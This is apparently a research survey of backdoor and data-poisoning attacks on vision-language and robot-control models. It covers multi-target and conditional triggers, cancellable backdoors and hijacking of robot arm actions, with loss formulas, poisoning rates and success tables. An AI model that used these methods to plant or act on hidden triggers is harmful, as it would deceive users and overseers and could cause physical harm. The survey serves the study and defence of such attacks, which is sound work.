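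| Attack | MiniGPT-v2 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended image | 71.95 / 27.28 | 92.35 / 7.43 | 45.45 / 46.05 |
| VL-Trojan | 75.83 / 22.50 | 92.18 / 7.73 | 40.75 / 46.20 |
| MTAttack | 99.03 / 0.20 | 98.13 / 1.85 | 95.55 / 4.25 |

On Qwen, MTAttack more than doubled VL-Trojan's attack success rate and removed most of the confusion between triggers. VL-Trojan makes each trigger separately and only moves it away from clean images, so its triggers can end up close to one another.

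However, interference between targets can't fully explain VL-Trojan's low success rate, because it succeeded only 4.0% of the time with a single target on Qwen and Flickr-30K. That test used 400 poisoned images, compared with 800 per target in the four-target test, so it may have had too few to plant any backdoor. This difference also makes it hard to tell from these experiments how adding a target affects the success rate.

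There was little interference to remove on LLaVA. Blending in a different picture for each target already gave an ASR of 92.35%, and MTAttack raised this by less than six points. The dataset also matters, since VL-Trojan reached 97.73% on MiniGPT-v2 with COCO photographs. On LLaVA, either part of the loss worked nearly as well alone as both did together. In a four-target test on COCO, the separating term alone gave 98.78%, the gathering term alone gave 98.48%, and both together gave 99.43%.

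Because the search doesn't use the targets, the attacker can tie the same triggers to other captions. Wang, Pang and colleagues replaced the public figures with road signs, offers of harmful help and links to websites, and the ASR on Qwen with four targets stayed between 94.6% and 96.8%. But each replacement required poisoning and training the model again, because the targets are fixed once training ends.

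The main tests use at most four targets. In an additional test on LLaVA with eight, MTAttack reached 96.83% on Flickr-30K with 3.16% confusion. Wang, Pang and colleagues write that MTAttack's advantage grows with eight targets, but on Flickr-30K its lead over the blended images shrank from 5.8 points to 4.1.

### IAG: a trigger that names its target

*IAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025; published at CVPR 2026) lets the attacker choose the target for each picture. It attacks visual grounding, a task in which the user describes an object and the model writes the coordinates of a box around it. Suppose a user asks for the traffic light in the crossing photograph, but the attacker has encoded "the parked van" in the picture. The model then gives the van's location. In the next photograph, the attacker could encode "the dog on the left".

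The generator, G, is an image-processing network that takes the picture and an embedding of the attacker's description:

x′ = x + G(x, z_o)

Here z_o is the embedding of the text describing object o. This embedding replaces Marksman's class number. Nearby embeddings have related meanings, so the generator can encode descriptions that were not in its training data.

To make a poisoned example, the attacker takes a picture with several labelled objects, encodes one of them, writes a question about another, and gives the encoded object's location as the answer. By default, 5% of the pictures are poisoned. The attacker then trains the generator and the model together on this loss:

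loss = L_LM + 0.5 L_rec

L_LM is the usual two-part backdoor loss, which trains the model to output correct locations for clean pictures and the attacker's locations for triggered ones. L_rec penalises visible differences between x′ and x. Joint training matters because the generator's triggers have to match the patterns the model learns to respond to. When Li and colleagues trained the generator first and the model afterwards, the ASR on InternVL-2.5-8B fell from 66.9% to 50.1%.

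An attack on an ordinary photograph counts as successful if the overlap between the model's box and the target's box is more than half of the total area they cover. For example, two boxes 100 pixels square share 8,000 of 12,000 pixels, or 0.67, if one is shifted 20 pixels sideways, but a 50-pixel shift lowers the figure to 0.33 and the attack fails. For ShowUI, a collection of web pages, the centre of the model's box has to fall inside the target's box.

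The table gives the ASR in percent. The figure in brackets is the share of objects a clean model located when the user openly asked for them.

| Test set | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL-2.5-8B | Ferret-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 58.9 (82.1) | 66.9 (90.3) | 48.9 (87.5) |
| RefCOCO+ | 54.7 (69.6) | 68.1 (85.2) | 40.7 (80.8) |
| RefCOCOg | 47.3 (78.0) | 50.2 (86.7) | 35.3 (83.9) |
| Flickr30k Entities | 40.0 (75.4) | 45.8 (81.9) | 53.8 (80.4) |
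| ShowUI | 25.7 (63.7) | 32.3 (76.7) | 34.7 (79.0) |

The figures in brackets give a rough ceiling, because the backdoor can't locate objects that the model can't find. On RefCOCO+, the ASR with InternVL was 80% of that ceiling. On ShowUI, it was 40% to 44% with all three models. A web page can contain hundreds of buttons and links, many with similar descriptions, so the trigger has to carry more precise information. Choosing objects at random succeeded less than 10% of the time on every test set.

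Altered pictures were also much less effective without the backdoor. The best of three attacks that did not poison the model succeeded 5.4% of the time on RefCOCO and 17.5% on Flickr30k Entities. One of the three searched for a suitable change to each picture, but for only 50 steps, compared with 500 to 12,000 in the connector experiments. A longer search might narrow the gap.

Much of IAG's success seems to come from encoding the attacker's description in the trigger, and less from adapting the trigger to the picture. Li and colleagues also tested the generator from Imperio, an earlier attack on classifiers, which uses the attacker's text but ignores the picture. With InternVL, it reached 65.5% on RefCOCO, almost as much as IAG, but only 16.0% on ShowUI. *IAG*'s supplement also compares the method with large sets of fixed triggers, where the attacker handles each new target by using the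 trigger whose training target was closest in meaning. The best of these sets reached 47.8% on RefCOCO with InternVL, so a fixed set can partly cover targets outside its list.

The supplement extends IAG from target locations to target sentences. LLaVA-1.5-7B learned to answer questions about pictures with whichever of 1,000 hateful sentences the trigger encoded. It did so 95.5% of the time on OK-VQA and 95.0% on VQAv2. All 1,000 sentences were in the training data, so the test shows that one model can learn many targets, but not that it could produce a sentence it wasn't trained on.

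Lin and colleagues' attack lets the attacker pick a caption after training, without a jointly trained generator. Each poisoned example has a small picture pasted into the corner of a larger one, with a caption that describes only the small picture. Because the small picture keeps changing, the model learns to describe whatever is in the corner. To hide the trigger, the attacker later searches for a faint pattern that affects a public encoder's embedding in nearly the same way as the pasted picture. This attacker only needs to contribute training data, while IAG's attacker trains and publishes the whole model. Lin and colleagues report high success rates for captions that were absent from the poisoned data.

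### What a choice of targets is worth to an attacker

The clearest benefit of not being limited to a fixed set of targets is that the attacker can choose one after the model is in use. IAG and the attack by Lin and colleagues demonstrate this in experiments, for locations and captions. An attacker who poisons a popular model today may not know which products will use it or which false outputs will be useful later. With a fixed set, they have to guess the useful targets in advance.

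An attacker also benefits from having several triggers for the same target, because in the design by Hou and colleagues, the others still work if a defender blocks one. The attack could therefore continue after one trigger is discovered, although the defender would then know that the model was poisoned.

An attacker might sell triggers to other people, though this is conjecture and none of these studies reports it happening. The attacker could sell each trigger in a fixed set to a different customer, who would learn nothing about the others. But if the model confused targets as often as Qwen did in VL-Trojan, nearly half of one customer's triggered pictures would produce another customer's message. If the attacker sold a trigger generator instead, the customer could aim at any target. A seller who wanted to charge for each use would therefore have to keep the generator and sell pictures with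 the trigger already added.

Sharing one model would also carry risks for these customers. With more triggers, a user or tester is more likely to set one off by accident, and the backdoors may depend on the same parts of the model. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues planted up to eight backdoors in each of several text models. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the trigger that made it switch to German, the trigger for French stopped working too. A defender who found one customer's trigger and trained the model to ignore it could therefore disable another customer's backdoor without knowing it existed.

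### How many targets fit, and of what kinds

Nobody has found the limit on triggers and targets in one multimodal model. Eight separate triggers worked on LLaVA, and a generator handled 1,000 sentences, so the four targets in MTAttack's main tests are the researchers' choice, not a maximum. A better test would keep the number of poisoned examples per target constant, add targets until the attack failed, and report the results for every trigger. It should also track normal performance, because a backdoor can lower it. InternVL with IAG's backdoor scored 78.4% on MMBench, a general test of questions about images, compared with 82.7% for the clean model.

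The number of backdoors one model can hold probably depends on how much their targets have in common. A model must memorise a thousand trigger-target pairs to learn a thousand unrelated triggers, whereas triggers from a generator can all follow one rule, such as "locate what the trigger describes". The ImageNet experiments fit this idea, because poison for some classes also helped attacks on others.

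It's also unclear whether one multimodal model can hold targets of different kinds, such as a refusal on one trigger, an advertisement on another and the answer to a different question on a third. *BackdoorVLM* planted its five objectives separately, and each MTAttack test used captions of a single type as targets. The evidence for mixtures comes from text models. Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors that switched the language, changed the sentiment, wrote a fixed sentence or changed the capitalisation, though some models failed to learn some of them. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes another eight backdoors, all planted in each of four text models. Their targets ranged from instructions to send out passwords or delete files to a false statement about the moon, and every backdoor succeeded at least 87% of the time. In a multimodal model,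 harder behaviours might need more poisoned data than easier ones, so giving each an equal share could leave some triggers much weaker than others.

None of these experiments tested whether a poisoned connector alone can hold several targets. The single-matrix connector described earlier suggests where interference would come from. With one target, the poison shifts the connector's output for an embedding e by a(u·e). With two, the shift is:

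ΔW e = a₁(u₁·e) + a₂(u₂·e)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the directions of the two seeds' embeddings, and a₁ and a₂ push the language model towards the two phrases. If u₁ and u₂ are at right angles, an input that matches the first seed gets only the first shift. If their cosine is 0.5, it also gets half of the second shift, and the language model may write the wrong phrase or a mixture. An embedding of 1,024 numbers allows at most 1,024 directions at right angles to each other, but clean inputs use many of the same directions, so the practical limit would be lower.

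An attacker could choose well-separated seeds, much as MTAttack separates its triggers. This would be harder across modalities, because encoders such as ImageBind are trained to give related sounds and pictures similar embeddings. A barking sound and a photograph of a dog, for example, would be poor seeds for two different targets. But this similarity might also let either a picture or a sound activate the target tied to a single seed, so the attacker could choose both the target and the modality used to activate it.

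## Triggers that depend on the task or the situation

A backdoor with several triggers responds to any one of them. An attacker can also require several things to be true at once. Such a conditional trigger works like a statement in logic. With the crossing photograph, the backdoor might activate only if:

- the sticker is visible AND the question contains a certain word;
- the sticker is visible and the question does NOT contain a cancelling word;
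- the question contradicts the picture, for example by calling the white van red;
- the sticker is visible and the user wants to know whether to cross, however they phrase it.

### Why training needs counterexamples

Suppose a poisoned model adds up the evidence for its trigger and activates when the total is above zero:

score = w_S S + w_K K + b

S is 1 if the sticker is visible, and K is 1 if the question contains the key word. Real networks are far more complicated, but this toy version shows what the training data must include.

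If the attacker trains only on inputs with both signals and inputs with neither, the weights and bias must satisfy b < 0 and w_S + w_K + b > 0. Setting w_S = 2, w_K = 2 and b = −3 works, since both signals give 1 and either alone gives −1. But w_S = 0, w_K = 4 and b = −3 fits the same data, and then the word alone activates the backdoor and the sticker has no effect. Training will tend to favour whichever signal is easier to detect.

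Counterexamples rule out this shortcut by pairing training inputs that meet only part of the condition with the normal answer. For an input with the word but no sticker, the normal answer requires w_K + b < 0, but the weights 4 and −3 sum to 1.

A cancelling word adds a term with a negative weight. If that weight is −2, an input with both signals and the cancelling word scores −1. To learn the negative weight, the model needs counterexamples that contain all three.

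No choice of weights makes the backdoor activate only when the picture and the question disagree. Let V be 1 if the van is red and Q be 1 if the question calls it red, with each 0 otherwise. The backdoor should activate when exactly one of them is 1, so w_V + b and w_Q + b must both be positive, while b, the score when both are 0, must be negative. Adding the two positive scores gives w_V + w_Q + 2b > 0, and so w_V + w_Q + b > −b > 0. The backdoor would therefore also activate when the picture and the question agree that the van is red. To detect disagreement, a model has to compare the two before it scores them, which a network with several layers can do.

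### Two keys in visual question answering

Walmer, Sikka and colleagues describe *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021) as the first study of backdoors in multimodal models. Their backdoor had two keys, a small patch in the middle of the picture and a word at the start of the question. When both were present, the model gave one fixed answer. The models had 23 to 210 million parameters and received pictures through a separate object detector, which the attacker could not change.

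Models trained only on examples with both keys generally learned to respond to one of them, usually the word. The researchers therefore divided the poisoned data into three equal parts. One part had both keys and the attacker's answer. Each of the other two had only one key and the correct answer. The three parts together made up 1% of the training data.

With plain coloured patches, the counterexamples only partly worked. The average ASR reached 80.1% for the best colour, but the word alone activated the backdoor on an average of almost 30% of questions. Walmer and colleagues suspect that the detector distorted or dropped the patch. In that case, the answering model cannot distinguish an example with both keys from one with only the word, so it cannot learn to give them different answers.

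They solved this by searching for a patch p that the detector would notice:

minimise over p: L_obj + 0.1 L_attr

L_obj is low when the detector finds a chosen object in the picture, and L_attr is low when it finds a chosen attribute, such as a colour. With the best patch, the ASR rose to 98.3% and the rate at which the word alone activated the backdoor fell to 1.1%. The patch alone activated it less than 0.3% of the time. Even at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the ASR was 91.1% and the word alone activated the backdoor 1.3% of the time.

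The small leak still matters for secrecy. Suppose the word appears in one question in 1,000 and something resembling the patch appears in one picture in 10,000. If the two are independent, only one input in 10 million contains both. Among a million inputs, the word alone would cause about 300 accidental activations at 30% leakage and 11 at 1.1%. Nearly all accidental activations would come from inputs that contain only one of the two.

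Using two keys also makes a backdoor harder to defend against. *TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) detected these backdoors much more reliably by reconstructing both keys together than earlier methods did by reconstructing only one.

### When the text overrides the picture

Text also accounted for most of the effect of the combined triggers that *BackdoorVLM* tested on newer models. The table is a truth table for one objective, refusal, on LLaVA-1.5-7B at a poisoning rate of about 1%. The plain pair is a word and a small noise patch. The optimised pair comes from VL-Trojan, which searches for both the patch and a short text string. For every poisoned example, the counterexamples add one input with only the text and one with only the patch. The last row gives the ASR in percent, and the other rows give leakage.

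| Text | Patch | Should activate? | Plain pair | Plain pair, with counterexamples | Optimised pair | Optimised pair, with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.0 | not reported | 0.0 | not reported |
| Yes | No | No | 100.0 | 79.1 | 100.0 | 9.3 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100.0 | 81.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 |

Without counterexamples, both pairs were only text triggers. A study that reported only the top and bottom rows would show no leakage and perfect success, which readers could easily mistake for a working conjunction, so evidence for a true conjunction has to include the two middle rows.

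Counterexamples weakened the plain trigger pair but did not make it require both the patch and the text. Across the benchmark's five objectives, adding the patch to the text raised the success rate by only 2.6 to 4.3 percentage points. The optimised pair came much closer to requiring both. For the jailbreak objective, it succeeded 99.3% of the time with both signals and 0.1% of the time with the text alone.

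*BackdoorVLM* concludes that text still dominates after this extra training. That fits the plain pair on LLaVA, but not the optimised pair. It also doesn't fit the plain pair on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which produced a refusal 93.6% of the time with both signals and 9.8% with text alone. How much text dominates seems to depend largely on how well the model detects the patch, as it did for Walmer and colleagues. On LLaVA at this poisoning rate, a small patch was too weak to work as a trigger by itself, so it was unlikely to work as half of a two-part trigger.

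A higher success rate with both signals doesn't prove a joint condition either. The benchmark's version of the dual-key attack trained LLaVA to replace one concept with another, without using counterexamples. It succeeded 22.6% of the time with text alone, 9.7% with the patch alone and 36.4% with both. Two triggers that worked independently would succeed about 30% of the time together (1 − 0.774 × 0.903 = 0.30), so only the remaining six points or so may come from the model combining the signals.

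### A meaning in place of a pattern

A trigger can also be part of the input's meaning. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025), the backdoor makes the model add a fixed phrase to its output whenever a chosen concept appears in an ordinary photograph. The attacker doesn't alter the picture, so a filter for strange pixels won't detect the trigger. The attacker also needs counterexamples, which are pictures that resemble the concept without containing it. If the concept were a dog, pictures of foxes and empty dog baskets would stop the model from responding to fur or to living rooms.

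*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a mismatch between the picture and the question as the trigger. If a user asks about the red van and the van is white, the model answers with one fixed word, but it answers normally if the van is red. Users could activate this backdoor by mistake, for example because they are colour-blind or call every tablet an iPad.

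The researchers created the mismatches by changing a colour or object in either the question or the picture. They kept a mismatch only if at least two of three vision-language models classified the item in the question as missing from the picture. They then fine-tuned four models, with 2 to 11 billion parameters, on 5,000 clean examples plus 250 mismatched ones.

The ASR was 99.2% to 100% for changed questions and 91.0% to 98.6% for edited pictures. These figures can overstate how often each mismatched version works, because a test item could have several versions and counted as a success if any of them worked. If an item had five independent versions that each worked 60% of the time, the reported ASR would be 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Zhong and colleagues also calculate a stricter rate that counts every version, which rises as they add more poison.

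Without matching pairs as counterexamples, a model could learn to respond to every question that mentions a colour. The ordinary training data already includes some such questions, which may explain why leakage was fairly low to begin with. With 100 mismatched examples, matching pairs activated the object version at most 1.1% of the time, but the colour version up to 6.8% on LLaVA. In a separate test with 150 mismatched examples, adding extra matching pairs cut LLaVA's leakage from over 4% to under 0.5%, while the ASR stayed above 85% for every model.

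Editing software might leave traces in a picture, and a model could learn to detect those instead of the mismatch. In a test that counts against this explanation for objects, models trained on edited pictures still responded to 93.4% to 99.6% of items when the picture was unedited and only the question had changed. The colour version transferred less well, with rates as low as 40.2%.

However, models trained on colour mismatches, where the question names the wrong colour, rarely responded to object mismatches, and the reverse was also true, with success rates between 0.8% and 20.8%. The models therefore learned a specific kind of mismatch rather than a general idea of disagreement between the question and the picture.

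Testers often ask about things that aren't in a picture to check whether a model invents them, and such a test would probably expose the object version of this trigger.

### Cancelling a backdoor

An attacker may want to switch a backdoor off while its trigger is present, for instance during an inspection. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) tests this on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The main model, SmolVLA, has 450 million parameters and controls a small robot arm.

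The most elaborate version of their backdoor needs three signals: a small offset in the arm's reported starting position, a noise pattern over the camera image, and a tag at the end of the instruction. Replacing that tag with a different one is meant to restore normal movement, even if the other two signals remain.

The researchers poisoned 20% of the demonstrations. Half of those paired the cancelling tag with normal movements. In the other half, three-quarters of the frames paired all three signals with the attacker's movement, and the rest were counterexamples covering the six combinations of only one or two signals.

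The table gives the share of 100 test frames in which the model's first predicted movement was close to the attacker's.

| Condition | Cube sorting | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 71% | 63% |
| Any two signals | 0% | 0% |
| Any one signal | 0% | 0% |
| No signals | 0% | 0% |
| Arm and image signals, with the cancelling tag | 0% | 0% |

The partial rows are weaker evidence for a perfect truth table than they seem. The partial test for the image used only half of the noise pattern, at half strength. When Syeda and Elmahallawy trained a two-signal version with an undivided pattern, the image alone activated it 12% of the time. According to the paper, the partial training examples left out the activating tag, even those listed as containing text, so it's unclear what the model learned about the tag by itself. Zero successes in 100 frames are also compatible with a true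 success rate of up to about 3%.

Requiring a combination of signals was also less reliable in the version that used only the arm and image signals. On cube sorting, the attack succeeded 79% of the time with both signals and never with only one. On the pick-and-place task, it succeeded 43% of the time with both and 46% with only one, so the second signal made no useful difference.

A robot can move abnormally even when the attack's success rate is 0%. In a version that used the arm signal and a tag, the arm signal without any tag never produced the attacker's movement. But only 24% of the predicted movements were close to those of an untriggered robot, compared with 95% when the instruction had the cancelling tag. Leaving out the activating tag was therefore enough to stop the attack, and adding the cancelling tag restored normal movement. The tests didn't include instructions with both tags,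 which would be the clearest test of NOT.

The cancelling tag also worked on OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, although the attack was weaker. Across four sets of tasks, the three-signal version succeeded 24.2% to 49.8% of the time without the cancelling tag and 0.6% to 3.0% of the time with it. OpenVLA doesn't read joint positions directly, so the researchers wrote the arm signal into the text prompt, which meant the attack used two modalities instead of three. They also filmed a physical arm performing the intended behaviour, but they scripted its movements and did not use a poisoned model.

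### A condition on wording or on the task

A backdoor can depend on the wording of an instruction, such as a tag it contains, or on the task the user wants done, which people can express in many ways. Syeda and Elmahallawy tested which of these their model had learned by varying the activating tag while keeping the arm signal.

| Change to the instruction | Attacker's movement |
|---|---|
| Trained tag | 67% |
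| Same tag in lower case, or with added spaces | 69% |
| Same tag in the middle of the instruction | 52% |
| Same tag at the start | 20% |
| Three other tags, absent from training | 10%, 32% and 48% |
| Plain-language phrases, including one with the same meaning | 0% |

The model had clearly learned a text pattern. Its response to unfamiliar tags is another sign that the training data lacked counterexamples, since the only other tag in that data was the cancelling tag.

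Few multimodal experiments seem to have tested triggers that depend on the task. The closest example may be *Hidden Ghost Hand* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which plants a backdoor in agents that operate a phone by reading its screen. The backdoor is trained to activate only when the user's goal contains a chosen request, such as changing a setting, and the session has reached a certain point, which the model recognises from its earlier steps, the current screen or its progress.

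Their loss has two terms:

loss = λ L_max + (1 − λ) L_min

L_min trains the model to produce the right action at every step, whether normal or malicious. L_max sorts the model's internal representations into four groups, one for each of the three triggers and one for clean steps, and pushes the groups apart. A step where the user's goal matches but the session hasn't reached the right point belongs to the clean group, so it serves as a counterexample.

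Cheng and colleagues report success rates of up to 99.7%, with about a 1% loss in normal performance. By comparison, a fixed trigger sentence planted in OS-Atlas-Base-7B, one of the agents they attacked, always worked, but the agent then chose the right type of action on only 74.6% of clean steps, down from 97.0%.

The session part of this condition depends on the situation, which no single phrase determines. The goal part is harder to interpret because, if the training goals share a phrase, the model could respond to that phrase without recognising the task. A high success rate on similar goals wouldn't show whether the model recognises the task.

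### What a convincing test would measure

To tell the two explanations apart, a tester needs requests for which they predict different results. Suppose an attacker wants the backdoor to activate when the sticker is visible and the user is deciding whether to cross. Every request in the table comes with the photograph showing the sticker.

| Request | If the condition is the wording | If the condition is the task |
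|---|---|---|
| "Can I cross now?" | Activates | Activates |
| "Is it safe to walk to the other side?" | Normal answer | Activates |
| "Translate 'Can I cross now?' into French." | Activates | Normal answer |
| "Can the cyclist turn left?" | Normal answer | Depends on how broadly the model has learned the task |
| "What colour is the van?" | Normal answer | Normal answer |

The paraphrase and the translation request are the most informative because they help show whether the model is responding to the task or to the wording. If the backdoor activated on 80% of paraphrases but only 10% of requests that merely quote the trained question, the model would mostly be responding to the task.

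The test paraphrases must not appear in the poisoned data, and preferably different people should write the training and test versions. If an attacker trains a model on 50 ways of asking to cross, the model could memorise all 50 and would then pass a test that reused them. Some test requests should share no important words with the training examples. Others should depend on the earlier conversation, such as when a user asks "Now?" after discussing the crossing.

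Testing related tasks shows how far beyond its intended condition a backdoor activates, as questions about Java did for the Python backdoor by Yan and colleagues. For the crossing, a tester could start with questions about walking, move on to cycling, driving and traffic lights in general, and report the activation rate at each step. A backdoor that activates on many related tasks is easier to find by accident, but if its condition is too narrow it will miss many of its intended victims.

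The tester should repeat every request without the sticker, and give the same inputs to a model that had the same extra training without the poisoned data. The tester should also report how close the partial-condition answers are to normal ones, because the robot experiments show that a model can behave strangely even when it doesn't produce the attacker's output. Each partial condition needs about 3,000 inputs, not 100, to rule out leakage above 0.1%.

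## Taking over the actions of robots and computer-using agents

When a backdoor changes a written answer, a person can notice the mistake before acting on it, but robots and computer-using agents act on a model's output directly. The cancellable triggers that Syeda and Elmahallawy tested could start a wrong movement, but to make a robot do a different job, an attacker needs it to perform many movements in a row correctly.

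### From an instruction to a movement

OpenVLA works much like the models that answer questions about pictures. It receives a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", but it generates seven numbers instead of a sentence:

a = (Δx, Δy, Δz, Δr₁, Δr₂, Δr₃, G)

The first three numbers specify how the robot's hand moves, the next three specify how it rotates, and G specifies whether the gripper opens or closes. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 steps and gives each step a token, so it can output movements the same way it outputs words. If Δx ran from −5 to 5 centimetres, each token would cover about 0.4 millimetres.

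The arm makes this small movement, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats. Newer models output a chunk of several movements at a time. One robot described below carried out 20 actions a second, so a ten-second task would take 200 actions.

*TrustVLA* (2026), a paper on defences, notes that the effects of a triggered error accumulate over hundreds of steps. A small error can therefore ruin a task, since a gripper that closes two centimetres to the side of a cup will miss it. Steering the arm through a different task is harder because each stage depends on the one before. To complete a five-stage task 86% of the time, an attacker needs a success rate of about 97% at each stage (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86).

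Camera feedback can hinder the attacker, because each new image gives the model a chance to correct a wrong movement and return to the user's task. It can also help the attacker if the trigger is an object in the scene, because each new image shows the trigger again.

### Failing a task or carrying out another one

*BadVLA* (2025), an early robot backdoor, was designed only to make the robot fail, and the paper left attacks with a chosen outcome for future work. Later attacks gave the attacker more control. According to *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, DropVLA makes the gripper open, while GoBA redirects the robot to a goal the attacker chose. *TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) controls how the robot fails, for example by making it grasp at a set distance from the object. BadVLMDriver, a 2024 attack on driving models, came before all of these, but changing a driving decision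 is a simpler objective than guiding an arm through a task.

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on three open models using LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups of ten. To plant the backdoors, they altered 4% of the demonstrations, the recorded movements a model learns from. The table gives average success rates in percent. The first two attacks change only what the camera sees and don't poison the model. TabVLA's backdoor is meant to open the gripper, but the researchers scored it by how often the arm stayed still throughout an attempt.

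| Attack | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMA, a visible patch | Task fails | 100.0 | 54.7 | 24.8 |
| FreezeVLA, an altered image | Arm stays still | 95.4 | 73.3 | 59.8 |
| BadVLA, with an object as trigger | Task fails | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| TabVLA, with image and text triggers | Arm stays still | 95.0 | 92.3 | 93.3 |
| BackdoorVLA | Arm carries out the chosen sequence | 75.4 | 51.6 | 48.2 |

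An attacker who only wants OpenVLA to fail doesn't need a backdoor, because the patch always worked without one. But on π0-fast, the backdoor gave the attacker a large advantage.

Failure rates can also include failures unrelated to the attack. Without a trigger, one backdoored SpatialVLA model completed only 19% of the tasks in LIBERO's hardest group, so a trigger that did nothing would seem to succeed about 81% of the time. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for better measures.

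### Making the arm carry out a chosen task

Li and colleagues concluded from the comparison that attacks using long sequences of actions chosen by the attacker were largely unexplored, although they did not test GoBA. They designed BackdoorVLA to carry out such attacks. In the training demonstrations, the attacker adds an object to the scene and a phrase to the instruction, then replaces the demonstrated movements with those for another task. The model is trained with the usual two-part backdoor loss.

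An attempt counts as successful only if the arm carries out the whole sequence. The success rate averaged 58.4%, but ranged from 10% to 100% across groups of tasks. In the group with the longest tasks, it averaged 28.1%. Altering 10% of the demonstrations instead of 2% raised OpenVLA's rate in that group from 7.8% to 49.4%. Without the trigger, the backdoored OpenVLA completed 87.6% of its normal tasks, SpatialVLA 61.0% and π0-fast 75.5%.

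The phrase alone reached 66.7%, higher than both triggers together, while the object alone reached 46.2%. The object-only figure matters most for an attacker who can leave an object in a room but can't edit the user's instruction.

Li and colleagues tested backdoors on a real Franka arm running π0-fast, whose normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate. They trained one model to put a piece of fried chicken in a bin when triggered, and another to put it on the plate. The arm carried out the attacker's chosen sequence in 50% of triggered trials and completed its normal task in 60% of clean ones. TabVLA's attack success rate fell much further, from more than 93% in simulation to 20% on the arm.

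The simulation experiments used target sequences chosen at random from the benchmark's own demonstrations. The models may therefore have learned many of these movements in ordinary training. If so, the backdoor only had to select one of them, which is easier than teaching the model a new skill.

### Control with 1% of the demonstrations

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduced the poisoning rate to 1% and left the instruction unchanged. The attack aims to make the robot pick up the trigger object and place it on a plate whenever that object is present, whatever the user asked for.

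The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker freezes the model and adjusts the object's texture, size and position until it draws the model's attention and makes the target movements more likely. In the second, the attacker trains two sets of add-on weights, one on clean demonstrations and the other on poisoned ones, and merges both into the model. Training them separately stops the far more numerous clean examples from overwriting what the model learns from the poisoned ones.

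Each number below is an average over the four LIBERO groups, with 500 clean and 500 triggered attempts per group. The last two columns compare Huang and colleagues' method with their rerun of BackdoorVLA at the same poisoning rate.

| Model | Normal tasks, clean model | Normal tasks, backdoored model | Chosen task, BackdoorVLA | Chosen task, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 72.2% | 10.6% | 75.3% |
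| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 93.2% | 16.8% | 79.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 91.1% | 17.9% | 78.3% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 93.2% | 16.6% | 80.3% |

This attacker also runs the training, so the low poisoning rate doesn't mean that someone who can only add demonstrations to a dataset could do the same. In one test on OpenVLA-OFT, the full method completed the chosen task 86.4% of the time, compared with 20.4% with an unadjusted object. With the adjusted object but a single set of add-on weights, the rate was 68.8%, so much of the benefit came from adjusting the object.

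Huang and colleagues also recorded the stage at which the other attacks failed. The arm nearly always approached the trigger object, but many GoBA attempts failed between lifting and releasing it, and many BackdoorVLA attempts failed between releasing it and placing it stably. A measure that counted only failed user tasks would miss these failures to control the later stages. On one group of tasks, GoBA made the user's task fail 94.2% of the time but completed the attacker's task only 35.6% of the time.

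The real-robot test used π0.5 on a small AgileX arm, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. When the trigger was present, the arm carried out the attacker's task, placing a cup on the plate, in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%) and failed the user's task in 72. Without the trigger, it completed 48 of 80 normal tasks (60%), compared with 62.5% for a clean model. The success rate for the attacker's task ranged from 40% to 70% across the four user tasks, but with 20 trials each, chance could explain much of the variation.

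### Ordinary scenes as triggers

An attacker can avoid bringing an object to the scene if the trigger is something that occurs there anyway. An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, used triggers such as an upside-down cup, and suggest an open drawer as another possibility. Their target, π0, doesn't choose movements token by token. It starts with random numbers, ε, and gradually turns them into an action, A:

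A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

As τ goes from 0 to 1, the random numbers ε become the action A. The model learns the velocity of this change, A − ε. For triggered scenes, the attacker trains the model to output a velocity towards a different action, A*, but only while τ is below 0.4. Another loss term keeps the size of the velocity close to normal.

An and colleagues argue that the later steps amplify this early error, but that isn't guaranteed. Suppose the correct movement is 10 millimetres to the right, the attacker's is 5 millimetres to the left, and the random starting value is 0. At τ = 0.4, a clean model has reached 4 millimetres to the right and the poisoned one 2 millimetres to the left. If the later steps were still ideal, they would correct the error by using a velocity of 20 instead of 10, and the result would still be 10 millimetres to the right. Since the attack works in practice, the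 poisoning probably affects the later steps too.

The attacker can lock the arm in a fixed pose or shift its movements by a small, constant amount. The table shows results for the shift, with an object's state as the trigger.

| LIBERO group | Normal tasks, clean π0 | Normal tasks, backdoored π0 | Tasks failed with trigger | Tasks failed with trigger, BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.8% | 96.0% | 91.1% | 13.4% |
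| Object | 98.8% | 98.8% | 73.1% | 68.9% |
| Goal | 95.8% | 97.8% | 100.0% | 11.2% |
| Long | 85.2% | 82.8% | 64.4% | 62.2% |

π0 can learn a fairly specific condition, since the measured attack rate was only about 10% when the cup was upright or on its side. But these results are failure rates, so they don't show that an attacker could use an upside-down cup to start a chosen task. People often leave cups upside down to dry, so a household could activate such a backdoor without any attacker present.

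### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

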